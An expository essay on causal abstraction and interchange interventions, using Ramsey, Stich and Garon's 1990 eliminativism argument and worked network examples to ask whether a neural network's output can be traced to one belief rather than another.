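# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as a test of which belief drove an output

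## What it means for one belief rather than another to cause an output

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes the inner workings of a more complicated system. To test whether an algorithm describes an artificial neural network, researchers propose which part of the network stands for which of the algorithm's variables, alter that part, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They usually use an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input while replacing part of its internal activity with what a different input produces there.

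A person often holds two beliefs that would lead to the same act, and people say that she acted on one and not the other. Philosophers have argued since 1990 about whether such a statement can be true of a neural network, and the test bears on this question. It helps to know what it means for a person to act on one belief and not the other, and in what sense that belief causes the act, before asking whether an experiment could settle the question for a network.

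### Alice and Inspector Clouseau

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, based their case on two examples. In one, Alice goes to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and believes she can do it from there. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be in. Either pair of belief and desire would have been enough to make her go. In everyday psychology, she could have gone because of the e-mail, the talk, or both, and evidence is needed to determine which. If she went only for the talk, her desire to send e-mail played no part in causing the trip, although it might well have caused it had she not wanted to see her assistant.

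The other story is about an inference rather than an action. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying, and he may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. According to Ramsey and colleagues, people assume in everyday psychology that there is typically "a determinate answer" to the question of which beliefs he used. Clouseau may have known for months that the hotel was closed without using that fact to reach his conclusion.

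If Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train, proof that the train did run would make him doubt his conclusion, at least until he remembered the hotel. He would have no reason to doubt it if he had relied only on his belief about the hotel. So a claim about which belief he used is partly a claim about what he would do in different circumstances.

Both stories presuppose what Ramsey and colleagues call propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meaning, and cause behaviour and other beliefs. "Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose one belief, or have it active or inactive, separately from the rest. Their example is Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. The paper argues that a certain kind of neural network has no such states, so it makes no sense to ask which belief the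 network used.

### Causes and interventions

Most of the experimental work on networks relies on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, which he set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003) and summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. It starts from the common-sense idea that a cause is something one can use to change its effect. More exactly, X causes Y if some intervention on X changes Y while suitable other variables stay fixed. Holding other variables fixed matters when X affects Y by two routes that cancel each other out. Changing X alone then leaves Y unchanged, but holding one route fixed reveals X's influence along the other.

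An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer fix it. Not every meddling qualifies. Take Alice's desire to talk to her assistant as X and her trip to the office as Y, and suppose the assistant telephones at breakfast and answers everything she meant to ask. Woodward's account puts four conditions on that call:

- The call alone must determine whether she still has the desire. If her old reasons for wanting to see him keep some hold on her, it has not done the job.
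- The call must not affect the trip by a way round the desire, as it would if it ran so long that she missed her bus. Drug trials face the same problem with placebos, where the act of treating patients helps them and the drug does nothing.
- Nothing that brought the call about may affect the trip separately. If the assistant rang because snow had closed the roads, the snow could keep Alice at home whatever she wanted. A barometer fails as a cause of storms for a similar reason, since air pressure drives both the dial and the weather.
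- The call must leave the other causes of the trip as they were. He had better not mention that the office e-mail is down.

These conditions refer to causes, so the account does not explain causation in terms of anything simpler, as Woodward accepts. The account is still not viciously circular, because one can check all four conditions without already knowing whether the desire causes the trip.

On this view, to explain something is to be able to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) applies this idea to computation using a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for each that computes its value from other variables. To intervene, one replaces a variable's rule with a constant and lets the remaining rules run. One can then answer a what-if question by calculating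 the values that result. Hall (2006), in *Comments on Woodward, "Making Things Happen"*, stresses that such rules do more than describe which values happen to occur together. To explain anything, they must still hold when someone changes the values.

### When a second reason stands ready

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that an event E depends causally on an event C when E would not have happened without C. This older, simpler test does not identify either of Alice's desires as a cause of her trip. She wanted to talk to her assistant and to send e-mail, and she would have gone in for either reason alone, so the trip did not depend on either desire by itself.

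Alice's case is one of preemption, in which one cause produces the effect and a second would have produced it had the first been absent. We would ordinarily say that the talk moved Alice and the e-mail did not. In overdetermination, two causes both operate and each is enough for the effect, so removing one does not change it. If Alice's case were like that, we would say that both the talk and the e-mail moved her.

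Hall's review contains a diagram of five idealised neurons whose equations fit Alice exactly. Let T be 1 if she wants to talk and M be 1 if she wants to send e-mail. Let U be 1 if the desire to talk is actually moving her, N be 1 if the desire to send e-mail is, and G be 1 if she goes. Then:

U = T

N = M(1 − T)

G = U + N − UN

In words, the desire to talk moves her whenever she has it. The desire to send e-mail moves her only if she does not also want to talk. She goes if either desire moves her. On the actual morning, T and M are both 1.

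| Intervention | U (talk moves her) | N (e-mail moves her) | G (she goes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set T to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set M to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set T to 0, keep N at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set M to 0, keep U at 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second and third rows show the simple test failing, and the fourth shows how to fix it. If we hold the backup reason at its actual value, which is idle, and remove the desire to talk, Alice stays at home. Removing the desire to send e-mail in the same way, in the last row, makes no difference. So the desire to talk, not the desire to send e-mail, caused the trip, as in the story.

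Geneticists reason in the same way, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulability points out. Suppose one gene complex produces a trait and a second, normally silent, takes over if the first fails. Knocking out the first does not visibly change the trait, so the experimenter keeps the second silent while varying the first.

Lewis's own remedy was to count one event as a cause of another if a chain of steps links them, each depending on the one before. This gives the right answer for Alice, since her trip depends on U and U depends on T. But the rule counts too many things as causes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, repeats a well-known counterexample in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of the ducking. Nobody wants to conclude that the boulder saved the hiker's life. The rule also misses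 some causes when a backup could still produce the effect right up to the end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) describes a terminally ill patient who dies of an accidental overdose of morphine. At no moment before her death would removing the morphine have saved her, so no chain of dependence reaches her death.

Keeping the backup fixed also has a drawback, though I think a smaller one for the present purpose. A factor can then count as a cause even if removing it alone would not prevent the effect. In *Three Concepts of Actual Causation*, Fischer (2021) separates causes that one can use on their own to prevent an effect from causes whose influence shows only when other factors stay in their actual state. He calls causes of either kind path-changing causes. Alice's desire to talk is of the second kind, so removing it would not help anyone who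 wanted to keep her away from the office.

Overdetermination needs a further step. If we change the second equation to N = M, both desires are active at once. Alice then still goes to the office when we remove T and keep N at its actual value, now 1. To show the influence of the desire to talk, we have to set N to 0, a value it did not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) attributes this step to the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. It gives the commonsense result that both desires were causes.

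The tester's freedom to give variables values they did not actually have needs a limit. Setting T to 0 in the original equations makes the desire to send e-mail matter, and a careless tester would count it as a cause of that morning's trip. The desire is a cause in the general sense that it is the kind of thing that sends Alice to the office, but it played no part that morning. Asking which belief drove a particular output means asking what happened on that occasion, so the chosen setting must not itself activate a reason that was inactive then.

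In a harder case, a major and a sergeant both order a corporal to advance. The corporal obeys whoever has the higher rank, and he advances. Beliefs could easily behave like these orders. Many people judge that the major's order was the cause, yet nothing interrupted the sergeant's order, so there is no inactive step to hold fixed. The corporal would still advance if only one of the orders were removed. Replacing an order reveals the difference, because he would retreat if the major's order were changed to "retreat" but not if the sergeant's were. An interchange intervention makes this kind of replacement, which gives it an advantage over methods that only switch parts off.

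The second case has the opposite problem. A lamp has a left and a right bulb, and a switch sends the current to one or the other. Filipa flips the switch to the right, Phoebe turns on the power, and the room lights up. It would have lit up even if Filipa had done nothing. But if we hold the left bulb at its actual value, off, and undo Filipa's flip, the room stays dark. The repair that worked for Alice therefore counts Filipa's flip as a cause of the light, although intuitively it only determined which bulb produced it. A state that only selects between two beliefs could be wrongly counted as a reason in the same way.

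### The choice of variables

The model gave the right verdict on Alice because it included U and N. Without them, only the two desires and the trip remain, and the equation is G = T + M − TM whether one desire blocks the other or both cause the trip. An experiment that changes only the desires and observes only whether she went therefore cannot distinguish preemption from overdetermination, because the two differ only in what happens between the desires and the trip.

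The same thing happens in a standard example, where Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on counterfactual theories explains, a model with variables only for Suzy's throw and the shattering implies that her throw did not break the bottle. If the model also has a variable for whether Billy's rock hits, and that variable is held at "no", her throw becomes the cause. The entry states that no situation has a uniquely correct model. Philosophers have proposed rules for telling good models from bad, such as that adding variables should not overturn a verdict, but they have not agreed on a list.

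Hall also notices this relativity. The choice of variables is easy for a system made of clearly separate parts, such as the neurons in his examples. For water running down rapids, he suggests dividing space into regions, but then no single set of variables stands out as the right one.

In Woodward's original definition, X was a cause of Y explicitly relative to a set of variables. Critics complained that this makes causal facts depend on how someone happens to represent the world. In 2008 Woodward removed the relativity from his most general notion of cause. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends his original, relative definition.

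For many purposes, it matters little that causal claims depend on the choice of variables. Once someone has chosen the variables, what happens under an intervention is a matter of fact, and two people who choose different variables may be answering different questions. The choice matters more for beliefs, because the variables we want are "the hotel belief is at work" and "the train belief is at work", and someone has to find states in the head or the machine that fit those descriptions.

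### What a neural network offers

An artificial neural network consists of many simple computing elements, or units. While the network processes an input, each unit takes a number, its activation. Connections run between units, and each connection has a strength, its weight. To get a unit's activation, the network multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the results, adds a constant belonging to the unit (its bias) and passes the total through a fixed function:

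a = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

In the simplest designs, the units are arranged in layers. The input layer receives an encoded version of the input, the output layer gives the answer, and the layers between them contain the hidden units. A training procedure adjusts the weights and biases over many examples until the answers are correct.

A network of this sort is a causal model in which each unit is a variable and the formula above is its rule. Overwriting an activation during a run is an intervention. It is a much cleaner intervention than a telephone call to Alice, because the experimenter can read and set any number in the system without changing any other rule.

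The difference between weights and activations can also be compared with an old distinction between standing and active beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues ask whether kangaroos are marsupials. Most readers have believed for years that they are, but had probably not used that belief that day. It was a standing belief that became active when they read the question. In a trained network, the weights persist from one input to the next, while the activations last only as long as the network is processing a given input. Standing beliefs might therefore be found in the weights and active ones in the activations, which are what interchange interventions change. Clouseau's case involves both kinds, since the question is which of two standing beliefs became active and caused his conclusion.

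Preemption can occur in language models, and Mueller gives "backup heads" as an example. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in a text to another, and some heads take over a job only when the experimenter disables the heads that normally do it. Someone who switches off components one at a time will find the regular head but miss its backup. With true overdetermination, the same procedure would miss both components and leave the experimenter with no hint of where to look. Testing every combination of components would solve the problem in principle, but large networks have far too many combinations to test. Besides silencing active components, Mueller recommends injecting activity into inactive ones to see whether the behaviour appears.

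It is less clear how often strict overdetermination occurs. Engineers can remove many of a network's weights with little loss of performance, which suggests a good deal of redundancy. But as of 2024, Mueller knew of no demonstrated case of strict overdetermination in a large language model, and he thought that parallel causes usually add up, each with some measurable effect of its own.

A small network gives an experimenter dozens of variables and a large one gives billions, but none of them is labeled "believes that the hotel is closed".

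## A 1990 network that stores sixteen sentences

Ramsey and colleagues built Network A to show what a network without separate beliefs would look like. It takes in a coded sentence such as "Dogs have fur" and outputs a number near 1 for "true" or near 0 for "false". It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. With one weight per connection and one bias for each hidden and output unit, it has 73 adjustable numbers.

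Eight input units encode the animal and eight encode the property. "Dogs" is 11000011, "cats" is 11001100 and "fish" is 11110000, where each digit turns one unit on or off. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by backpropagation, a standard method, and stopped when the output was consistently above 0.9 for ten true sentences and below 0.1 for six false ones. A dash in the table marks a sentence they left out of training.

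| Property | Code | Units on | Dogs | Cats | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fur | 00001111 | 4 | true | true | – |
| paws | 00110011 | 4 | true | true | – |
| fleas | 00111111 | 6 | true | true | false |
| legs | 00111100 | 4 | true | – | false |
| scales | 00110000 | 2 | false | – | true |
| fins | 00001100 | 2 | false | false | true |
| gills | 00000011 | 2 | – | false | true |

The trained network also gave the right answers for two sentences that were not in its training set, "Cats have legs" (true) and "Cats have scales" (false). Ramsey and colleagues mention this to rebut critics who thought such networks could not generalise.

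The codes suggest how it might have done so. Every fish property activates two units, and every other property activates four or six. A network could therefore get all sixteen sentences right by detecting whether the animal is a fish and whether the property activates only two units. The sentence is true if both hold or neither does, and the same rule gives the right answers about cats' legs and scales. Only examining the trained network could show whether it works this way, and if it does, it gets the sixteen sentences right without storing each one separately.

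### From the network to the conclusion about beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues contrast Network A with the semantic network, an older kind of memory model in which each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Propositional modularity is built into such a model, because a modeller can delete the node for one proposition without changing the others, and can trace a search to see whether it reached "Cats have paws".

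In Network A, many weights, biases and hidden units contribute to each answer, and each of them contributes to answers about many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of the network represents any one sentence. They therefore think it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of a particular sentence played a causal role in an answer.

Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B in the same way as Network A, on the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra sentence would be one more node, but Networks A and B differ in many places, and none of the differences can be picked out as the belief about eggs. Everyday psychology also treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a group about which one can generalise. Both networks hold that information, as would indefinitely many others trained on slightly longer or shorter lists,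 but Ramsey and colleagues see nothing that these networks share when described in terms of units and weights.

Training normally starts from random weights, so two networks trained on identical lists can also end up different throughout. Widespread differences between A and B are therefore weak evidence about how B stores its seventeenth sentence. The networks that classify "Dogs have fur" as true do have something in common, which is that their 73 numbers produce a high output for that code. But this describes only what the networks do, and the argument is about whether they have a working part that could be active in one episode and idle in another.

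The whole argument runs as follows:

1. Everyday psychology assumes propositional modularity, so a belief can help to cause one output and play no part in another.
2. Some connectionist models (models of the mind as a neural network) spread their information widely over weights and biases. Their individual hidden units have no natural interpretation as symbols. Their builders offer them as theories of thinking itself, and not of the hardware on which thinking runs.
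3. Models with these features contain no discrete, meaningful states that cause some outputs and play no part in others.
4. So if such models give the best account of human belief and memory, people have no states of the kind that everyday psychology calls beliefs.
5. In that case beliefs do not exist, just as phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released, does not exist.

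The condition about theories of thinking matters because a network could otherwise run a semantic network as a computer's circuits run a program, and the beliefs would then be in the program. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky compared the relation between connectionist and traditional models to that between quantum and classical mechanics. Ramsey and colleagues, who use his account of connectionism, think the replacement of the caloric theory of heat is a better comparison, because physicists abandoned caloric, the fluid that was supposed to be heat, rather than keeping it under another description.

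The last step is an instance of eliminativism, the view that some category of things people talk about does not exist. Stich had sketched this argument from networks to eliminativism in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a 1988 commentary on Smolensky. But a theory can be wrong about things that do exist. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but not that there were no planets. Ramsey and colleagues say that we should reject a theory's entities when nothing in its successor is similar enough to identify them with, and they admit that deciding this is a judgement call.

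They defend only the conditional, not the claim that the human mind works like Network A. They accept that someone who finds it absurd to deny that beliefs exist could use their argument against connectionism instead. So it does not refute them to point out that Network A is a toy, or that Henry can learn where his keys are from one remark while Network A would need retraining.

### Where a discrete encoding might hide

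Step 3 is the one an experiment could challenge. Ramsey and colleagues consider three suggestions about where discrete beliefs might be in a network like theirs.

One possibility is that the encoding exists but is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, and someone looking at the memory would not know where the sentence was. But a person who knew the system well enough could still erase that sentence and no other. Perhaps the weights of Network A encode its sentences in the same way.

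Ramsey and colleagues concede that they have no argument that comes close to ruling out a covert encoding of this sort, and that if someone found such an encoding, their argument "would be seriously undermined". But they put the burden of proof on the critic, who must show that such an encoding is likely and not merely possible. That was reasonable in 1990, when nobody had a systematic way to look. It also makes the paper's central claim empirical, because "It makes no sense to ask" then means something closer to "nobody has given us reason to think there is anything to find".

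Another suggestion is to identify beliefs with patterns of activation. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. These define a point in a four-dimensional space, and each sentence has its own point. Ramsey and colleagues object that beliefs last, whereas a pattern of activation disappears when the input changes. A person has a great many beliefs at once, even while asleep, but a network has at most one overall pattern at a time.

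This is a reason to doubt that activation patterns are standing beliefs, but they could still be active beliefs, which need not last beyond the occasion. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that the two kinds of belief don't have to share a single account. Theories that describe thought as operations on inner sentences also treat the two kinds differently, because no system could hold a separate inner sentence for everything a person believes.

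The remaining suggestion combines the two. A standing belief could be a network's disposition to produce a certain activation pattern when it receives a certain sentence, much as a dry sugar cube is disposed to dissolve. Such dispositions last, but Ramsey and colleagues answer that they are not separate causes. When the network responds to one sentence, it also has dispositions to respond to others, and the researchers see no way to say that one of those other dispositions helped produce this response and another did not. Clouseau's belief about the train can affect what he does while his belief about the hotel has no effect, and they find nothing in Network A that corresponds to this difference.

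However, Network A may be too simple for a fair comparison. It receives one sentence and returns one verdict, and it never draws a conclusion from two independent premises. The closest it comes to Clouseau's situation is "Cats have legs", where one might ask whether its verdict depended on "Dogs have legs", on what it had learned about cats, or on a general rule. A network that never had to use one belief instead of another cannot show that networks in general lack the distinction.

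### Can shared parts play separate roles?

Forster and Saidel (1994) replied most directly to step 3 in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. They take the argument to depend on the principle that if the units and connections encoding one representation are causally active, then so is every other representation encoded in them. They offered a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as very simple and says that one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over the network.

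A defender of the 1990 argument can question whether the same features of the network are both distributed and discrete. If the discrete features belong to particular units, and the distributed features cannot be switched separately, the network is not a counterexample. "Distributed" can mean two things here. A piece of information may be spread over many units that store nothing else, like a sentence scattered over a computer's memory. Or many pieces of information may share the same units, which Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, following the philosopher Andy Clark, calls superpositional storage. The second kind of storage is the one that makes it hard for each piece of information to have a separate causal role.

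Even complete sharing does not rule them out, as a little arithmetic shows. Let p and q be two pieces of information, and let two hidden units have the activations

h₁ = p + q

h₂ = p − q

Both units carry both pieces of information, and neither unit has a meaning on its own. Adding the same amount to both activations changes only p, while raising h₁ and lowering h₂ by the same amount changes only q. A later unit that adds the two activations responds only to p, and one that subtracts them responds only to q, so the two pieces of information can have entirely separate effects. Inspecting or disabling one unit at a time would never reveal this.

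So the principle about shared parts is false in general, and the observation that every part helps with many sentences does not establish step 3. This does not show that Network A contains a covert encoding. Its four hidden units leave room for at most four independent quantities of this kind, far fewer than sixteen.

### Clark, Smolensky and higher-level descriptions

According to Stich's *Do True Believers Exist?* (1991), Clark accepted that it must be possible to say which beliefs caused an act, but thought that counterfactuals were enough, without any appeal to inner parts. Suppose a man sees a car crash and dials 999. He would not have dialled if he hadn't believed there was a crash, but he would have dialled even if he hadn't believed that cats have fur. On this view, the belief about the crash was a cause and the belief about cats was not, however thoroughly the network mixes its information.

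Stich replied that this fails for Clouseau, who might have relied on his belief about the hotel if he had lacked the one about the train. He stressed that such cases are common because people often have several beliefs that would lead to the same conclusion.

Clark's test fails here as Lewis's did for Alice, and it could be repaired the same way, by holding the backup belief idle. But an experimenter can do that only if there is some state to hold fixed, and Ramsey and colleagues deny that there is. Clark's proposal works for a belief about cats' fur that has nothing to do with the emergency, but when there is a second sufficient reason, it requires the discrete states it was designed to avoid.

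Clark later took a more radical line in *Associative Engines*. Stich reports that Clark denied that everyday psychology has to treat beliefs as straightforward causes. Clark borrowed Daniel Dennett's view that someone is a believer mainly because others can reliably predict her behaviour by assuming she has sensible beliefs and desires. He added that a believer must be able to recognise her own past mistakes in applying a concept and be capable of conscious experience. Stich doubted that his cat could meet the condition about mistakes, though his family was sure the cat had beliefs.

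Smolensky's work suggests a different kind of higher-level answer. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), he held that a network's numerical variables stand for features finer-grained than the concepts people consciously use. If so, a belief such as "dogs have fur" would have to be a pattern at a higher level of description, and it is unsurprising that no single hidden unit means it. The toy example with p and q has patterns of this sort. But calling a pattern a belief does not show that it belongs in a causal explanation. We would want evidence that changing the pattern changes what the network does in the way that a change of belief should.

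Stich and Ted Warfield answered both men in the chapter *Do Connectionist Minds Have Beliefs?* By then, Stich's position had changed. Citing the chapter, he said he was not at all convinced that the existence of beliefs depends on what ordinary people think about them. He also thought philosophers, himself included, should stop making claims about ordinary people's views without running experiments to find out what those views are.

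Stich explained the change in his 1991 paper. Getting from "everyday psychology is wrong about beliefs" to "there are no beliefs" requires a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. On a strict theory, a few mistakes are enough for the word to refer to nothing, but then the same would be true of the terms in almost every scientific theory. On a lenient theory, "phlogiston" might refer to oxygen, and phlogiston would exist. The 1990 paper assumed that the correct theory lay somewhere in between. Stich now suspected that there is often no answer to whether the terms of a badly mistaken theory refer to anything. This undermines step 5 but not step 3. An experiment could still decide step 3, because whether a network has separate states that explain its outputs doesn't depend on what the word "belief" refers to.

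### Egan's denial

Egan accepts that everyday psychology treats beliefs as inner causes, and grants something like propositional modularity. She denies that ordinary people have any view about how those causes are built. Children attribute beliefs competently by about age six, and there is no evidence that they think a belief must be a separate piece of machinery. On her account, everyday psychology would be falsified by a discovery such as Martians moving most people's bodies by remote control. *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology* (Bogdan 1993) also denies that everyday psychology is committed to any definite architecture of the mind. Bogdan had gone further in 1991, arguing that everyday psychology is a social practice for sharing information about people and not an early theory of the mind.

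Egan challenges the inference that if no discrete part represents a proposition, the representation of that proposition plays no causal role. The inference would hold only if distributed representations had no causal effects, and Ramsey and colleagues never argue that they have none. She also thinks that a state can be discrete in one science without being discrete in a lower-level science. Her example is the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a unit with its own effect although the laws of biochemistry do not single out the structure that makes it up. The example is awkward because biologists had already traced the disease to a single changed letter of DNA, but her general point does not depend on it.

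The point is right, but it does not answer the question about Clouseau. Geneticists are entitled to treat a gene as a unit because they can vary it while keeping other genes the same, and observe a particular difference in the organism. A belief may not need its own place in a network, as Egan argues, but something must still make it true that the train belief was at work and the hotel belief was not. It is hard to see what could do so if no change to the network affects one belief without the other.

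She qualifies the idea that beliefs can be lost one at a time. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something. A test for discrete beliefs should therefore allow closely connected ones to change together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism describes the dispute as still controversial. It mentions another objection, that networks whose signals travel only forwards are too weak to explain even short-term memory, so a lack of beliefs in them would prove little about a network adequate for human thought.

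### What would meet the concession

The question has come up again with language models. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls for methods that interpret a system's mechanisms in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire, because knowing which concepts a system represents does not tell us what it believes or wants. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think attempts to match internal features to beliefs are too fragile, and want to ground interpretation in behaviour. Behaviour must be part of the evidence, but Alice's case showed that it can be the same whether one reason pre-empts another or both operate.

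The test closest to the word-processor example would be to erase one sentence from a network's weights and check that the others survive. Researchers have since developed ways to edit single facts in language models. By itself, this test would be too easy to pass. Network A has 73 adjustable numbers and only sixteen sentences to get right, so a small adjustment may well weaken its answer to "Dogs have legs" and barely affect the other fifteen. There may be many such adjustments, and some could also change the answer to "Cats have legs" while others leave it alone. The experimenter would then reach opposite conclusions about whether the network had relied on its belief about dogs, depending on which adjustment she counted as removing that belief.

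A more demanding test begins with a hypothesis about how the network reaches its answers. In a hypothesis for Network A, F is 1 if the animal is a fish, S is 1 if the property turns on only two units, and the answer is "true" when F and S are equal. "Dogs have fur" has F = 0 and S = 0, and "Fish have scales" has F = 1 and S = 1. Both sentences are true, and the network normally answers "true" to both. In the test, the network runs on "Dogs have fur", but whatever part of its hidden activity stands for F is replaced with what "Fish have scales" produces there. The hypothesis predicts that the answer will switch to "false", because F would now be 1 while S stayed 0. If this and the other swaps came out as predicted, that would be good evidence that the answer depends on F and S as separate states, even if every hidden unit carries some of both.

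It would suggest that the network relies on a general rule, and would not show that it has a separate belief that dogs have fur. It would also suggest that Ramsey and colleagues could not find sixteen beliefs because this task does not require sixteen. To fully meet the terms of their concession, an experimenter needs a network with at least two stored beliefs that could each produce the same output, and a state for each that she can change without changing the other. Each state must affect the output on some occasions and be idle on others. When she holds the idle state fixed and changes the active one, the output must change in the way she would predict from the belief's content. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to analyze a closely related question, namely what it takes for a system to carry out a given computation over representations.

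The burden of proof also limits how flexible the search can be. A sufficiently flexible procedure might find states that fit the hypothesis in any network, even one that has learned nothing. Its success would show only that a discrete encoding is possible, which Ramsey and colleagues had already granted.

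## A network that compares pairs of objects

A researcher looking for a discrete encoding hidden in shared units needs an exact definition of what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm, and a method for finding states that no single unit contains. Theorists of causation and computer scientists worked out the definition between 2017 and 2021. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) added the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They tried it on a small network that compares two pairs of objects, and found two separate states spread over the same units.

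### When a simple model fits a complicated one

Medical researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease. They tested this with diets that changed the total, and the trials disagreed about whether a higher total made heart disease more or less likely. The total is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk, and HDL cholesterol, which lowers it. The effect of raising the total therefore depends on which kind a diet raises, so a model with a single variable for the total cannot predict it.

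*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to show that two models of the same system should agree about the effects of interventions. One can intervene on the detailed model and translate the result into the terms of the simple one, or translate the intervention first and carry it out on the simple model. If both methods always give the same result, the simple model is an "exact transformation" of the detailed one.

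Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, asked when a model that describes people in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions is faithful to one that describes their neurons. They thought exact transformation was too easy to achieve because a modeller can choose separately how to translate states and how to translate interventions, and a convenient pair of choices can hide important differences. In their stricter definitions, the translation of states determines the translation of interventions. The strictest definition, constructive abstraction, also requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups.

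Their election example has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and the simple model records only each group's total vote. The intervention "make voter 3 vote yes" has no counterpart in the simple model, because it does not fix any group's total. The comparison between the two models has to exclude interventions of this kind.

### The definitions

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied constructive abstraction to neural networks. The low-level model L is the network, with a variable for each unit, and the high-level model H is the algorithm it may be carrying out. Let L(x) be the values of all the network's variables when it runs on the input x. Let L with the subscript I←i be the network after an intervention sets the variables I to the values i.

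An alignment map, τ, connects the two models. It gives each high-level variable a group of units, along with a rule that translates the activations of that group into a value of the variable. Some units may belong to no group. H is a constructive abstraction of L under τ if, for every input x and every intervention on whole groups,

τ(L_{I←i}(x)) = H_{τ(I←i)}(τ(x))

The left side intervenes on the network and then translates the outcome. The right side translates the input and the intervention and then runs the algorithm.

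The rules for inputs and outputs come from the way people use the network. If its builders treat an output above zero as "true", the map assigns "true" to that output. The rules for the variables in between aren't known in advance, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, construct them by running the network and the algorithm on the same input. They map a group's activations in that run to the value its variable has in the algorithm. If two inputs give the group identical activations but give the variable different values, no consistent rule exists, and the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that grouping.

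This construction provides no translation for activations that no input produces. An interchange intervention avoids them because it copies its values from a real run. In the example from 2021, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then adds the third to their sum. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If some location in the network holds the sum of the first two numbers, copying its activations from the source run into the base run should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If such swaps produce the predicted output for every pair of inputs, the network uses that location as hypothesized.

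A more familiar method is to train a second model, called a probe, to read a quantity from the activations. A probe can succeed even when the network doesn't use that quantity. In the addition network, the activations that hold x + y might also be correlated with z, so a probe could read z from them. Swapping those activations would show that z doesn't affect the output through them.

The equation for constructive abstraction either holds or fails, and a network that has learned a complicated task will rarely satisfy it exactly. Experimenters therefore report interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For swaps from one source, it is

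IIA = (pairs of base and source on which the two outputs agree after the swap) / (all pairs tested)

A network that always answers correctly in ordinary use can still have a low IIA, according to a Stanford AI Lab blog post, because it may reach its answers by some other method. IIA is also an average, so a map that fails badly in a rare case can still score well. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern's *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) had used a stricter measure of the fit between two models, their largest disagreement under any intervention.

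### An "and" network worked by hand

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the search for hidden states with a network that has only two hidden units. It receives two inputs, each 1 for "true" or 0 for "false", and should answer "true" only if both are true. Its hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20° ≈ 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20° ≈ 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

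The output is o = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and the answer is "true" if o is above zero.

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | o | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0] | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| [0, 1] | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| [1, 0] | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| [1, 1] | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The network is right every time. The hypothesis is that it carries out an algorithm with two intermediate variables. V₁ copies the first input and V₂ copies the second. The algorithm answers "true" if both are true.

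The obvious alignment map pairs h₁ with V₁ and h₂ with V₂. To test it, take [0, 1] as the base and [1, 1] as the source, and swap the state for V₁. In the algorithm, V₁ becomes true and V₂ is already true, so the answer should be "true". In the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94, and the output is

0.60 + 0.94 − 1.80 = −0.26

The network answers "false", so the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under this map.

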